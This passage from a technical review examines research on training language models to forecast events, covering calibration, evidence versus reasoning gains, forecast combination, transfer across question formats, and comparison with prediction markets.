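An untrained model can lose many points through overconfidence alone, and correcting that doesn't require insight into particular events. For *Future-as-Label*, we can estimate how much a simple correction would have achieved. The untrained model's ECE on the Metaculus questions was 0.2175. Murphy's reliability term averages the squares of the same gaps, so it is at least the square of ECE, which is 0.047 here. Replacing each forecast with the observed frequency in its bin would have removed about that much loss, while training removed 0.068. On the generated questions, the same calculation gives at least 0.030 out of 0.045. A statistical correction could therefore have produced about two thirds of the improvement, or more, on both sets.

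The share of questions that resolved yes also matters when judging these scores. In the dataset that the same group later used to compare scoring rules, 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes. If the share was similar among the 500 generated questions here, forecasting 28.5% on every question would have scored about 0.204, only slightly worse than the trained model's 0.198.

*AlphaBet* has the best evidence on where its gains come from. For every question and date, the researchers saved the search results and articles that the untrained and trained agents each found in four runs. They then gave this material to models without search tools and asked for forecasts. They measured the value of better reporting by comparing different models on the same material, and the value of better research by comparing the same model's forecasts on different material.

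Training the reader improved its Brier score by 0.060 (from 0.702 to 0.642) with the untrained agent's evidence and by 0.058 (from 0.686 to 0.628) with the trained agent's evidence. Switching from the untrained agent's evidence to the trained agent's improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016, depending on the reader, but it helped all four readers, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in the training. So the trained agent finds articles that are more useful to readers in general, not only to itself.

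More than half of the gain in reporting appears even when the models see only the question. In that setting, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than giving every outcome the same probability, and the trained model scored 0.765, a difference of 0.035. The trained model has apparently learned not to make confident guesses without evidence. The remaining 0.025 or so of the gain suggests that it also draws better conclusions from what it reads.

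Better evidence and better reporting together lower the score from 0.702 to 0.628, a drop of 0.074, compared with a drop of 0.105 in the main test. Most of the difference comes from the untrained model, which scored 0.731 as an agent in the main test and 0.702 in the reading test, where it read its own evidence. One likely reason is that the main test gives an unusable answer the worst possible score, while the reading test scores it as if it had assigned equal probabilities and retries answers that were cut off. Some of the improvement in the main test may therefore come from finishing the task properly.

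Evidence matters, even though better evidence contributes little to the gain from training. Without any evidence, the trained model's score worsens from 0.628 to 0.765. Training adds little here because the untrained agent already finds most of the useful articles. Mantic's results are similar. Without the prepared research and mixture tool, its trained model never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model scored with them. Chandak and colleagues also found that supplying retrieved articles raised accuracy by 9% to 18% for models of various families and sizes.

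Training on forecasts of each event from several dates also helped. When *AlphaBet* trained on only one date per event, the Brier score was 0.668 instead of 0.626 (lower is better). The benefit of using several dates was largest, at 0.072, for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed, compared with 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Early forecasts may gain most because the news contains little useful information at that stage. However, the single-date run had only about a quarter as many event-date pairs, so it repeated each one almost four times as often over the same number of training steps, which may explain some of its disadvantage.

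### Combining forecasts

Combining several forecasts from one model can't remove the errors they share. In *Future-as-Label*, taking the median of seven forecasts from untrained Qwen3-32B improved the Brier score on Metaculus questions only from 0.247 to 0.239, and on the generated questions the score worsened from 0.243 to 0.248. Calibration got worse on both. One forecast from the trained model was far better than the median of seven from the untrained one.

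Combining models is more useful when they make different mistakes. The best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found had two from its trained model, giving that model 40% of the weight, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 gave similar forecasts, so combining them helped little, but each improved when combined with either Grok 4 or the trained model. To test how replaceable each model was, Mantic removed it and searched for the best combination of the others. Performance fell most without Grok 4 and second most without the trained model.

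For a company that already uses several large models, this may be more useful than the trained model's narrow lead when used alone. But Mantic appears to have chosen the weights on the same questions it used to score the combination, which favours weights that happen to fit those questions. The 40% figure would need to be confirmed on a new tournament.

Combining forecasts also affects *AlphaBet*'s comparison with BLF, which leaves GLM-4.5-Air untrained but has it keep a structured record of its beliefs while it researches. On Forecast-Dojo, BLF scored 0.671 by averaging four forecasts, while *AlphaBet*'s single forecasts scored 0.626 on average. Averaging *AlphaBet*'s forecasts too would almost certainly have widened its lead.

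### Does the skill carry over?

Most of the improvements carry over to questions from another source. *Future-as-Label* trained only on generated questions, yet improved more on human-written Metaculus questions. *AlphaBet* trained on Polymarket events and also improved on FutureX. FutureWorld's agents trained on yes-or-no questions, then did better on multiple-choice questions and on predicting numbers such as the price of pigs.

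The format can still matter. When Chandak and colleagues trained only on open questions, the model did not improve on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they added 2,000 of these to the final training set. *AlphaBet* retrained GLM-4.5-Air with their method and got 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo, worse than the model's 0.731 before this training. Format partly explains this result. The method produces one answer with a confidence, so the evaluators had to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other outcomes, even if the model would have rated one of them almost as likely as its answer. On FutureX, the same training improved the model's score from 0.612 to 0.583.

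Forecasting training also made OpenForecaster-8B better calibrated on questions that involve no forecasting, including the short factual questions in SimpleQA and the exam-style questions in GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues suggest using this to reduce invented answers, for example by having "I do not know" replace any answer with a confidence below 0.1. The result is consistent with *AlphaBet*'s test without evidence, since a model that has learned to give lower confidence to its guesses about the news may well do the same for its guesses about chemistry.

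Chandak and colleagues checked whether forecasts about events up to 2028 were consistent with one another, since Brier scores can't be computed until the outcomes are known. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5, a trader could profit from the contradiction whatever happens. Training reduced inconsistencies of this kind by 44%. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong. For example, a model that gives every event and its opposite 0.5 passes this particular check.

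### Against the market

Polymarket's prices had a Brier score of 0.151 on the 1,265 questions, so training closed about two fifths of the gap between the 14-billion-parameter model and the market. *AlphaBet*'s agent also did worse than the crowd, by 0.40 nats in log score on Forecast-Dojo when both forecast on the same dates. This means the crowd typically gave the actual outcome about 1.5 times as much probability as the agent did, compared with about 2 times before training. The models were at a disadvantage in these comparisons because they saw only headlines or archived news articles, while traders could use live odds, weather models and private knowledge.

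A model can be less accurate than the market and still make profitable bets against it. To test this, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues simulated buying one share per question at the quoted price plus one cent for costs. They bought yes if the model's probability was above the market price and no if it was below. The ReMax ensemble made $52 on $433 spent, and o1 made $39. Nearly all of the ensemble's profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Where the market was confident, betting against it did no better than chance.

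If the prices were right and the questions independent, the total profit from 1,265 such bets would have a standard deviation of about $14. Luck alone would then be very unlikely to produce a profit of $52, but it could account for the $13 lead over o1. The true uncertainty is larger because the questions aren't independent, as several can depend on the same match or the same day's weather.

The untrained model also made a profit, which is a reason for caution. If a 14-billion-parameter model can beat the market by reading headlines, some prices may have been out of date, or the filter may have missed some later news. A real trader might also have paid much more than one cent above the last price in a market with few participants. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues warn against treating the simulation as an estimate of what the model would earn in financial markets.

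In the autumn of 2025, Mantic's system beat the community forecast and most of the professional forecasters in the Metaculus Cup, a live competition where it could not have benefited from later news or from choosing convenient questions. But the system used off-the-shelf models that had not been trained to forecast, so the result is stronger evidence about research and prompting than about training with scoring rules.

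Most tests of the trained models were chosen and run by the models' own developers. Mantic passed over a more recent tournament because it separated strong forecasters from weak ones less clearly, which is a sensible reason but leaves room for a favourable choice. *AlphaBet* and Forecast-Dojo have the same lead author. *AlphaBet* notes that its confidence intervals cover variation between test questions for one trained model, not variation between training runs. In the comparison of scoring rules, results differed by up to 0.0047 between random seeds, which is small next to most of the improvements in the table but larger than many of the gaps between competing systems.
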